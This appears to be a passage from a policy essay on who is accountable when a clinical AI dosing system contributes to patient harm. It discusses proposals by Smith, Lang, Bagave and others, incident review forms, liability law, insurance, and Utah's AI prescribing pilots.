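Software updates make the comparison with doctors even harder. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis of radiology AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in which 44.9 per cent of the devices had received a new software version. If the developer updates the dosing system between the bleed and the review, the hospital may restrict a version that did not make the error.

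Retraining a system can still be part of holding someone to account. In 2012, a 12-year-old boy died of sepsis soon after a New York hospital discharged him, and the hospital then introduced new checks before discharge. Lang and colleagues think the hospital owed this change to the boy and his family as well as to future patients. Similarly, the developer may owe it to the woman to correct the dosing system, in which case retraining would be part of the developer's accountability to her as well as maintenance of the system.

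### Sharing by what each party could foresee

Several proposals set out who should carry out these tasks. In *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making*, Smith, Birchley and Ives propose that clinicians and developers share responsibility according to what each could foresee. They argue that a company which designs a system to influence treatment should owe patients a duty of care, as clinicians do. They would hold a company that breaches this duty responsible for the harm if it acted freely and a reasonable person could have foreseen the consequences.

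Developers meet the condition of acting freely more clearly than doctors do. Nobody forces a company to sell a dosing system, but a doctor may be under pressure to use one because an official body recommends it, her hospital has paid for it, an insurer expects her to use it and a patient asks for it.

Smith and colleagues illustrate foreseeability with a system that estimated the risk of dying from pneumonia. Asthmatic patients in its training data had died less often than others because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. The system therefore treated asthma as a sign of low risk. No hospital used it, but if one had, a rushed doctor might have sent an asthmatic patient home. Smith and colleagues think the doctor and the developer could both have been responsible if the patient had died. The doctor should have known the patient needed more care, and neither the doctor nor the developer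 had made sure the system would identify him as high-risk.

On this view, a developer cannot escape responsibility by warning users to check everything, because it can foresee that they will sometimes check badly. It can also predict that errors will occur, though perhaps not which ones. Smith and colleagues call the outputs of such systems "foreseeably unforeseeable".

This argument could make developers partly responsible for every error, however careful they have been. Smith and colleagues reduce that risk by protecting developers that identified a danger and took steps against it. Reviewers would then need to check for specific precautions, such as whether the developer had tested the dosing system on patients whose kidney function was falling.

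Smith and colleagues do not set fixed shares. They want the parties to agree on criteria before a hospital starts using the system, and a review to decide the proportions after each incident. They leave the criteria open, but a hospital could write some into its contract with the developer. For example:

- The developer answers for errors in the kinds of patient it said the system could handle.
- Whoever designs the screen answers for important information missing from it.
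- The doctor answers for information displayed next to the dose, provided that she had time to read it.
- The hospital answers for how many orders it asks one doctor to supervise.

By these criteria, the developer would have a share of the accountability in all three variants if it had said the system could handle failing kidneys. The doctor would have a share only in variant A. The criteria identify who is accountable, but not what percentage each party bears.

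Smith and colleagues also consider regulating the individual engineers who build clinical AI, as professional bodies regulate doctors. They doubt that anyone could trace a harmful recommendation to one engineer's work, so they suggest treating the company as a single responsible group.

### Taking on responsibility without being to blame

Sharing by foreseeability has little to offer when everyone took reasonable care. Lang and colleagues have such cases in mind. They identify four duties that become hard to fulfil when nobody can see how a system reaches its conclusions:

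- anticipating when the system will be wrong, and for whom
- explaining its recommendations to patients
- answering for harm after it has happened
- preventing the same error from happening again.

Under one proposal, hospitals and clinicians would explain harm and answer for it, and developers would anticipate and prevent it. Each party would take on these duties voluntarily, without being to blame for the error.

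Lang and colleagues base this on an idea from the philosopher Shlomo Cohen called "forced supererogation". An act is supererogatory if it is good but goes beyond duty. Normally, it is not wrong to decline such an act. In a forced case, however, the only alternative is wrong, although nobody is to blame for choosing it. They think that refusing responsibility is wrong because the developers, the hospital and the clinicians all chose to rely on a system that they knew would sometimes fail in ways they could not explain.

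People can take on this responsibility partly by declaring it. In Lang and colleagues' example, the radiologist who deferred to the AI system says that he relied on a technology that is rarely wrong, and that he caused the patient grave harm. He ends, "I am sorry to have failed in that charge." The hospital might help with the patient's financial losses, and the developer would use the error to improve the system.

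A patient might treat such an apology as an admission of fault and sue. Lang and colleagues reply that a system which improves diagnosis should lead to fewer errors overall, so clinicians need not be worse off. That may be true of clinicians as a group, but an individual clinician who apologises could still be sued.

The apology does not fit every variant of the blood thinner case. In variant A the doctor is at least partly to blame, so answering for the bleed would not go beyond her duty. In variant B she may not have failed at anything, and it would be more honest for her to say that she signed the order, that the screen did not show the latest kidney result, and that she is sorry. She may not have chosen the system either, since a doctor on her first night shift has to use whatever the hospital has installed.

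The proposal also depends on goodwill. If a developer refuses to do its part, Lang and colleagues would say it acts wrongly but is not to blame, which gives the hospital little leverage. The hospital could use the purchase contract to require the developer to accept the task, but the developer would then have an ordinary contractual obligation.

In *Meaningful Responsibilisation*, Wiliński and Ranisch set two conditions for when it is reasonable for physicians to take on responsibility in this way. The physician must have the expertise to fulfil the duties involved, and the responsibility must fit her professional role, including the legal and moral limits of her specialty. Without such conditions, they warn, hospitals could scapegoat their staff or assign responsibility more or less at random.

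The doctor in variant A meets both conditions, since prescribing is part of her role and she knows how kidney function affects the dose. In variant B she has the same general expertise but lacks the fact she needs to apply it, so whether she meets the first condition depends on how strictly one reads it. Variant C is closest to random assignment if the doctor is accountable for the order only because she was on duty when the system placed it. The conditions apply only to doctors, so they don't determine what the hospital or the developer should be accountable for when a doctor fails to meet them.

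An AI system can hardly volunteer to take responsibility. Verdicchio and Perin quote a European ethics advisory group that regards the ability and willingness to take moral responsibility as integral to being a person. A developer could program the dosing system to display an apology after every reported error, but that would not show that the system was willing to take responsibility.

### Joint accountability in three tiers

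Bagave and colleagues, who wrote *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems*, treat everyone involved as one chain, from the people who collect the data to the clinician at the bedside. Patients entrust their health to the whole chain and usually cannot tell its members apart. The framework divides accountability into three tiers:

1. **Product.** Each party answers for what it produces. The products are the data, the AI model and the treatment plan, and each has its own rules and overseers.
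2. **Process.** Each party answers for how it works. It keeps records of its decisions and of the trade-offs it made, so that auditors can check them.
3. **Decision.** The clinicians and the AI team answer jointly for the treatment decision, because both influenced it.

In the blood thinner case, the low weight the system gave the latest kidney result is a fault in the product. If the developer never tested the system on patients with failing kidneys, that is a fault in the process. The signed order belongs to the third tier, where the doctor and the developer would have to account for it together. Bagave and colleagues want developers to make their systems' outputs easier to explain, mainly so that doctors and developers can exchange information, but they do not think explanations alone can solve the problem.

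The framework is useful for sorting faults, but its third tier is incomplete. Bovens's definition requires a forum, and Bagave and colleagues acknowledge that no body oversees the whole chain. The hospital can question its doctor but may have no power to question the developer's engineers. *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era* proposes a possible remedy, a system of accident investigation that collects and shares objective information about adverse events. Bagave and colleagues also leave open how much accountability each party should bear and have not yet tested the framework in practice.

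One proposal cites a paper that recommends joint accountability between humans and machines, but itself divides accountability between healthcare professionals and the AI team. Smith and colleagues, Lang and colleagues, and Wiliński and Ranisch also assign responsibility only to humans and their organisations. A hospital could therefore adopt any of these proposals while rejecting the view that clinicians and AI systems share accountability.

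### The blood thinner case in an incident review

Hospitals already have a procedure for investigating harm. The Society of Hospital Medicine's *Adverse Event Analysis and Intervention* (2025) recommends that unit leaders assess each event and take their assessment to a central patient safety team. The team may then use root cause analysis, a structured method for finding underlying causes and deciding how to address them.

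The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI recommend that hospitals report AI incidents through their existing reporting systems, according to *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026). The National Law Review adds that hospitals should report near misses and unsafe recommendations, with patients' identities removed.

Ordinary reports often lack the details needed to review an AI incident. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a study of 266 reports to the FDA about devices that use machine learning, of which 16 per cent involved actual harm. Such reports rarely separate the AI's contribution from problems with hardware, data transfer or the user. Sebin and Karaman Sebin therefore want each report to include the product and version, the state of its inputs, its output and stated uncertainty, the user's response and the action that followed. Hospitals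 and developers also have a legal reason to keep such records. Berz (2026) notes in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that courts may hold missing information against a party that should have preserved it.

A review of the three variants might record the following.

| | Variant A | Variant B | Variant C |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system proposed | Too high a dose | Too high a dose | Too high a dose, which it ordered itself |
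| What the screen showed | The dose and the latest kidney result | The dose only | One order in a long list |
| What the doctor checked | The dose, but not the result next to it | The dose, which looked normal | Perhaps nothing |
| Who signed | The doctor | The doctor | Nobody |
| Who answers to the patient | The doctor, with a senior colleague | A senior doctor for the hospital, with the prescribing doctor present | The manager who approved automatic ordering, with a doctor who is treating her |
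| Change to the system | More weight on the latest kidney result | The same | The same, and a request for approval when kidney function is falling |
| Change to the screen | A warning when kidney function is falling | The latest result next to the dose | The riskiest orders at the top of the list |
| Change to the staffing | Time to read results before signing | A pharmacist's check until the new screen is ready | A limit on how many orders one doctor supervises |

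In variant A, the review has to find out why the doctor missed the number. If she was simply careless, she is more accountable than if she had signed sixty orders that hour. The hospital might also consider reminders of responsibility like those in Liu and Wu's experiment. Those reminders appeared only when physician and AI disagreed, so the doctor in variant A would not have seen one, because she had not entered her own dose. The hospital could require doctors to enter their own dose before seeing the system's proposal, at least for dangerous drugs, although this would take time. Liu and Wu caution that doctors may stop noticing reminders after a while.

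In variant B, a reviewer who saw only a signed order and a bleed would probably record a prescribing error. Jabin's *Understanding the Limits of Patient Safety Classification Systems* describes a similar case, in which a badly designed ordering screen lets a physician enter the same drug twice. Depending on the categories available, a hospital could record this as a medication error, a user's mistake, a workflow issue or a software design problem. Jabin argues that such categories make it seem normal to blame design problems on "use error", and that hospitals then respond with more training. Training the doctor in variant B would not help the next doctor who uses the same screen.

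In variant C there is no signature to examine, so the review has to ask who allowed the system to order blood thinners for patients with failing kidneys, and who decided how many orders one doctor could watch. Sebin and Karaman Sebin say that clinicians need usable information about uncertainty, the authority to override the system and enough time to verify its output. The supervising doctor had the authority, but she may have had neither the information nor the time. If so, the hospital should answer for the order.

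### A separate entry for the AI system

Suppose the hospital adds a line to its review form for the AI system's share of accountability. In variant B, the reviewers might assign 40 per cent to the developer, 30 per cent to the hospital and 30 per cent to the system. Without that line, they would divide all of it between the developer and the hospital.

The extra line would barely change the four tasks. The patient would hear the same explanation, and the developer would make the same correction. The system could not bear a sanction for its 30 per cent. If the hospital and the developer each paid only their own share of the patient's costs, nobody would pay the system's share, so the reviewers would have to reassign it to a human party or leave her without that money. They could avoid this by letting the shares add up to more than 100 per cent, but then nobody would have to do anything about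 the system's share.

In variant B, the record of what the screen showed already protects the doctor, and in variant A, the line might protect her from criticism she deserves. Both points weaken a possible defense of the line, which is that it would protect a doctor whom hospitals could otherwise turn into a liability sink.

The line could also help a hospital notice that the same system was involved in several incidents, but the product, version and output fields would reveal this just as well, without implying that the system is accountable for anything. Noticing the pattern would be useful because, as Jabin warns, hospitals may record one shared fault as several unrelated events.

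A single figure for the AI's share could hide useful information. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a study of a language model in 16 Kenyan primary care clinics, where reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 consultations. Sixty-seven of those recommendations appeared in the final notes. The first number measures how often the model gave harmful advice, and the second measures how often that advice got past the clinician. A hospital needs both numbers because correcting the model and giving clinicians more time to check are different remedies. Reviewers could also come to use an entry for the AI as a convenient label, like "use error", and stop asking who designed the screen.

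The hospital could keep the line but require a named human next to it, who would carry out the system's part of each task, much as a guardian acts for a child. This would leave no share unclaimed. In variant B, the obvious people to name are whoever approved the screen and whoever is responsible for safety at the developer. A thorough review would already list both on the form.

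## What liability law and insurance do now

An incident review doesn't have to decide how much responsibility each party bears, but a court that awards the woman compensation for her bleed has to decide who pays and how much. She could sue the doctor, the hospital or the developer, each under different rules, but not the dosing system itself.

### Claims against the doctor, the hospital and the developer

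To win against the doctor, the woman would usually have to prove negligence, meaning that the doctor did not take reasonable care and that this failure caused the bleed. *Explainability matters* (Wei, Verona and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual standard as a conscientious average doctor in the same situation. In variant A, such a doctor would have read the kidney result next to the dose. In variant B, the claim depends on whether such a doctor would have looked for a newer result, and in variant C on whether such a doctor could have found one bad order in a long list.

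Causation is hard to prove because some patients bleed even on the right dose. Suppose 60 of every 100 bleeds at the excessive dose would not have happened at the right dose. A court that asks whether the mistake more likely than not caused the bleed would award full compensation. If the figure were 40, the court would award nothing. Wei and colleagues note that France, Italy and many American states soften this rule by compensating patients for a "loss of chance", meaning a lower probability of recovery.

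The hospital has to pay for the negligence of doctors it employs. But the law does not treat software as an employee who can be careless, so an error by the dosing system does not make the hospital liable in the way a nurse's error would. The hospital can also be negligent itself, for example by installing a system untested on patients with failing kidneys, or by giving one doctor too many orders to watch. In some countries the patient has a contract with the hospital, and the hospital then usually has to prove it was careful.

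The claim against the developer is different because product liability doesn't require carelessness. A manufacturer pays for the harm a defective product causes, on the principle that whoever profits from a product should bear its costs. The woman would have to show that the low weight on the latest kidney result is a defect. In the European Union, a product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. Wei and colleagues point out that an algorithm that misses a lesion may perform badly without being unsafe in this sense. The dosing system is an easier case because too much blood thinner is plainly dangerous.

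American developers may have another defence, the learned intermediary doctrine. Courts developed it for drug companies, which can meet their duty to warn patients by warning the prescribing doctor. In *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, Etkin and Joralemon (2026) think it may still protect a developer whose system advises a clinician. They add that some scholars doubt whether a doctor can be a real intermediary for a system whose reasoning she cannot see.

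The doctrine fits variant A best. In variant B, a warning about kidney patients in the manual would do little to help a doctor who could not see that this patient's kidneys were getting worse. In variant C, nobody exercises judgement before the order takes effect, so the reason for protecting the developer largely disappears. The doctrine also covers only failures to warn, so the woman could still argue that the system's design was defective.

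Claimants have also faced uncertainty over whether software counts as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a US federal court held in May 2025 that a chatbot can be a product for design defect claims, despite the disclaimers in the company's terms of service. The parties settled in January 2026, before any appeal, so the ruling does not bind other courts, though it suggests how they may rule.

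### Why claims tend to reach clinicians

A patient who can choose between defendants has good reasons to avoid suing the developer. Wei and colleagues cite a study that found only 547 product liability cases in 25 European countries between 2000 and 2016. Litigation is expensive, and it costs more when the technology is complex. To prove a defect in the dosing system, the woman would need experts to examine its code and data. In variant A, a printout of the doctor's screen might be enough to prove negligence.

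According to Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2025* (2025), the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards that license American doctors, recommended in April 2024 that its members hold clinicians liable for an AI system's mistakes. A researcher quoted in Physicians Practice (2026) thinks liability now falls mainly on physicians and hospitals. She found surgeons sceptical about holding manufacturers liable without a clear defect, though some wanted manufacturers to share accountability if a surgeon had followed the AI's output properly.

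Wei and colleagues use a simple model to show how these rules could influence a doctor who cannot tell when a system is wrong. The following version of it counts losses as positive numbers. If she overrules the system and it was right, she bears the whole loss, *L*. If she follows it and it was wrong, she shares the loss with the manufacturer and pays a smaller amount, *X*. In the other two cases she pays nothing. If the system is right with probability *p*, her expected losses are:

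- following the system: (1 − *p*) × *X*
- overruling the system: *p* × *L*

A clinician does better by following the system whenever *p*, the probability that it is right, is greater than *X*/(*X* + *L*), where *X* is her part of a shared loss and *L* is the whole loss. If *X* is 50 and *L* is 100, following the system protects her as long as it is right more than a third of the time, even though a system that barely met that threshold would be terrible.

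The model raises a problem for the shared-accountability view. If the AI system took some of the blame and the doctor's share fell from 50 to 25, she would do better by following any system that was right more than a fifth of the time. Shifting the same amount of blame to the developer would have the same effect on her, but the developer could respond to the cost by improving the system.

The model assumes that a doctor who overrules a correct system is always liable, but a doctor with good reasons often would not be. The model also leaves out any evidence she has about the particular patient, so it describes variant B better than variant A. Wei and colleagues themselves accept that agreeing with the system would not protect her if a diligent doctor would have noticed the error. Still, it is plausible that liability pushes doctors toward agreeing with the system, and mock jurors in *When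 Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* judged doctors less harshly for accepting AI advice. Etkin and Joralemon report that some legal scholars expect further pressure, because failing to consult a good AI system could itself become malpractice.

### Who pays the machine's share

When several parties cause one injury, many legal systems hold them jointly and severally liable. The patient can then collect the full amount from any one of them, and whoever pays has to recover the other parties' shares from them. This protects the patient if one of the parties is bankrupt or cannot be found.

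Suppose a court awards the woman $1 million in variant B and divides the blame as the hospital's review form does, with 40 per cent for the developer, 30 per cent for the hospital and 30 per cent for the AI system. She collects the full amount from the hospital, which then seeks a contribution from the developer. The system owns nothing, so the other two must cover its $300,000. If they split it in proportion to their own shares, the developer ends up paying about $571,000 and the hospital about $429,000. They would have paid the same amounts if the court had given the system no share and divided the blame between them four to three.

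If each party owes only its own share, the woman collects $700,000 and loses the $300,000 share assigned to the AI system. Many American states have limited or abolished joint and several liability, and Utah has abolished it. Under such rules, a hospital or developer would save money by persuading the court that the system was partly to blame.

A defender of shared accountability could reply that the system's share is moral and was never meant to determine who pays. That avoids the problem, but it leaves the share with no use in court. For the share to matter there, someone has to provide the money to cover it, and lawmakers have so far mostly moved in the opposite direction.

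### Statutes and rulings on AI

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not defend themselves by arguing that the AI caused it autonomously. The hospital and the developer could still argue that they did not cause the bleed, that nobody could have foreseen it or that someone else was at fault.

Air Canada tried a similar defence before a Canadian tribunal in 2024. Its chatbot had given a customer, Jake Moffatt, wrong information about bereavement fares, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal rejected this argument and awarded Moffatt C$812, according to Medsker and Virmani (2026) in *The accountability vacuum*. They warn that his case was unusually simple, with one victim, one clear cause and a tribunal that could hear it. The bleed has several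 possible causes, and the parties would dispute each of them.

Some American states have gone further and ruled out legal personhood for AI. A 2024 Utah law forbids the state's public bodies to recognise AI as a legal person, and the same ban covers bodies of water, plants and the weather. Idaho has a similar law. These laws settle who can be a party in court, not whether a machine could ever deserve blame. But their practical effect is consistent with the conclusion of *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* (Zhang and Zhang, 2023) that humans still bear the legal duties.

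The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, explicitly treats software as a product. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so older rules still apply to a dosing system sold before then. Under the new directive, courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove. Both changes would help the woman with the hardest part of her claim against the developer. Companies liable for the same damage are liable jointly and severally.

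A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove claims based on fault. The European Commission has withdrawn it, so a claim that a doctor or hospital used an AI system carelessly still depends on national law. As a result, a patient may find it easier to prove a claim against the developer than against the hospital.

The EU's AI Act regulates how companies build AI systems and how organisations use them, but it does not determine who compensates a patient. Developers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop them. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A hospital that put one doctor in charge of several hundred orders, as in variant C, might breach this duty, and the breach could help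 the woman prove negligence. According to Medsker and Virmani, however, a later package of changes has delayed meaningful enforcement to 2027 and 2028.

Medsker and Virmani also worry that organisations use required human review to protect themselves legally. They think a reviewer needs a technical way to block the system's action, as well as the information and time that Sebin and Karaman Sebin call for. If a court examined these points in variant C, the hospital could not avoid liability just by showing that a doctor had the power to cancel orders.

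### Giving the system a legal place of its own

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider whether the most sophisticated autonomous robots could eventually become "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they cause. Lawmakers have already given companies a similar status, letting them own property and be sued, simply because it was useful.

An electronic person would need its own money, which would have to come from the developer or the hospital. The main objection is that they could provide too little. A developer might set up each dosing system as a separate person with $10,000, leaving injured patients to sue an entity that could pay no more than that. Lawmakers could require enough capital or insurance to cover serious injuries, but the patient's protection would then come from those funds, which lawmakers could require of the developer directly.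 Electronic personality might still be convenient if so many companies contributed to a system that a patient could not tell which to sue, but a rule making one company answer for all of them would solve the same problem. The Commission never proposed electronic personality, and by 2020 the Parliament itself had decided that AI systems did not need it.

The lawyers Jason Chung and Amanda Zink suggested that courts treat medical AI like a consulting physician, a specialist whom the treating doctor asks for advice. The advantage for a patient is that she could argue that a competent specialist with the same kidney results would not have proposed that dose, instead of having to find a defect in the code. In variant B, she would almost certainly be right, and the AI, unlike the doctor, had the latest result.

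But a human consultant has a licence to lose, usually has insurance, and can testify about why he gave the advice. The dosing system has none of these unless a company supplies them. Lawmakers could keep the useful part of the proposal by making the developer liable whenever its system's advice falls below the standard of a competent specialist. The developer would then answer for the system much as a hospital answers for an employed doctor, and the system would not need to be a legal person.

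The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill from an American advocacy group, would give clinical AI a more practical legal role by defining liability, billing codes and insurance requirements. The institute compares this with how nurse practitioners and physician assistants gained their roles through supervised practice. The comparison is weak on liability, because a nurse practitioner personally owes duties to her patients and a licensing board can discipline her. The bill would also require a supermajority vote for any rule that restricts what AI may do. The institute wants to stop doctors from protecting their own business, but this requirement could also delay a restriction after patients had been harmed.

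Compulsory insurance avoids most of these difficulties. Many countries require drivers to insure their cars without treating the car as partly to blame for a crash. Similarly, a law could forbid anyone to sell or run a dosing system without insurance for the injuries it causes. Insurers might charge more for systems with a bad record, which would reward developers for fixing them. At first, though, insurers would have few claims on which to base their prices, and a software update could make those claims out of date.

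Liability insurance pays only if someone is liable. A compensation fund could also help patients when no one is, as in some versions of variant B, where everyone took reasonable care and no court would find a defect. New Zealand already compensates people injured by medical treatment without requiring them to prove fault. Critics fear that such funds let careless developers pay too little. A fund could reduce that risk by charging each developer according to the harm its systems cause, or by reclaiming money from those that were negligent. It would still not give the woman the explanation or apology she is owed.

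### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is testing something close to variant C. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can set aside particular state rules for a limited time so that a company can try an AI product. The first medical pilot lets a system from Doctronic renew existing prescriptions. The terms are in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft" in the title.

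One of the drugs on the list is apixaban, a blood thinner. The system may renew it but not change the dose, so it could renew a dose that stopped being right when the patient's kidneys got worse. It asks patients about new conditions and side effects and whether they have had the appropriate laboratory tests, and it has to refer complex or contradictory cases to a physician. If a patient has had her blood test but does not know the result, the system and a physician reviewing the case might not learn the result either.

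Under the original plan, physicians would review renewals for the first 250 patients before the prescriptions reached a pharmacy, renewals for the next 1,000 patients afterwards, and 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month from then on. The state later tightened the first step by requiring 250 prescriptions for each group of drugs before that group can advance. In April 2026 the state's medical licensing board asked for the pilot to be suspended. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), on the ground that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. In July, KSL's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* reported that physicians were still reviewing every renewal, but that the company expected to automate renewals fully soon.

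Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026) reports that the board's chair, speaking for himself, had asked who would be liable for a harmful refill. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the state's answer, which is the same at every stage. A licensed physician is the prescriber of record for each prescription, patients keep all their legal remedies, and the company must carry insurance that covers the AI or set aside its own money.

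Under the agreement, the state will not take licensing action against a provider merely for being the named prescriber of Doctronic's renewals, as long as she has no direct contact with the patient or another provider. A patient could still sue her. Once renewals are issued without review, the physician may know nothing about a prescription except that her name is on it. The state describes her as accountable but has waived one of the main ways of holding her to account, presumably because disciplining her for a decision she never saw would be unfair.

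The agreement also comes close to treating the system as a provider. It requires "Participant's artificial intelligence technology" to meet most of the duties of a telehealth provider. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told KSL that the state has in effect given a medical licence to something that is not human. For liability purposes, however, the permission belongs to Doctronic, which loses its exemption if the system fails to meet those duties.

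A second pilot, run by Nolla Health, goes further because its system issues new prescriptions. The pilot covers only acne creams and gels, so serious harm is unlikely. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), each prescription carries a clinician's name, although no person writes it. The physicians' role shrinks in three stages. No court has ruled on such a case, so the last column lists the claims that ordinary liability rules would probably support.

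| Patients | What physicians do | Likely claims after an injury |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approve each prescription before it goes out | Against a physician who carelessly approved it, and against Nolla |
| Next 400 | Review prescriptions weekly, after they go out | Mainly against Nolla; against a reviewer who missed an error while there was time to prevent harm |
| All later patients | Check at least 10 per cent each month | Mainly against Nolla; against the named physician if she was careless in approving the system's rules or supervising it |

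The state requires two independent physicians to approve each prescription in the first stage, though HealthDay mentions only one. Before Nolla can move to the second stage, its system must agree with the physicians in at least 95 per cent of cases and must not have missed any condition that should stop a prescription. A severe adverse event at any stage returns the pilot to full physician review. These rules make harm less likely, but in the last stage up to nine prescriptions in ten may reach patients without a physician reading them. A patient harmed by one of these would find it hard to win a negligence claim against the named physician, and compensation would depend on the company.

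It therefore matters whether the company can pay. Doctronic told Fortune (2026) that it has a malpractice policy that covers its AI and holds the system to the same legal standards as a doctor. Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) also attributes the claim about a policy to the company. The October 2025 agreement required Doctronic to have sufficient financial resources but did not mention insurance. The state now says every pilot must have insurance or self-insurance, though self-insurance is weaker protection if the company is a start-up that could run out of money.

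*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reported in March that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for the system. The state now says that companies in its pilots may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, and the agreement preserves patients' right to sue regardless. Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, told Marketplace that courts have not decided whether the company has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription, mostly because no one has asked them to rule on it.

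Even if the policy is as broad as Doctronic says, it does not give the AI a share of the liability. A policy that "covers the AI" pays what the company or its physicians owe when the AI makes a mistake, just as car insurance pays what the driver owes.
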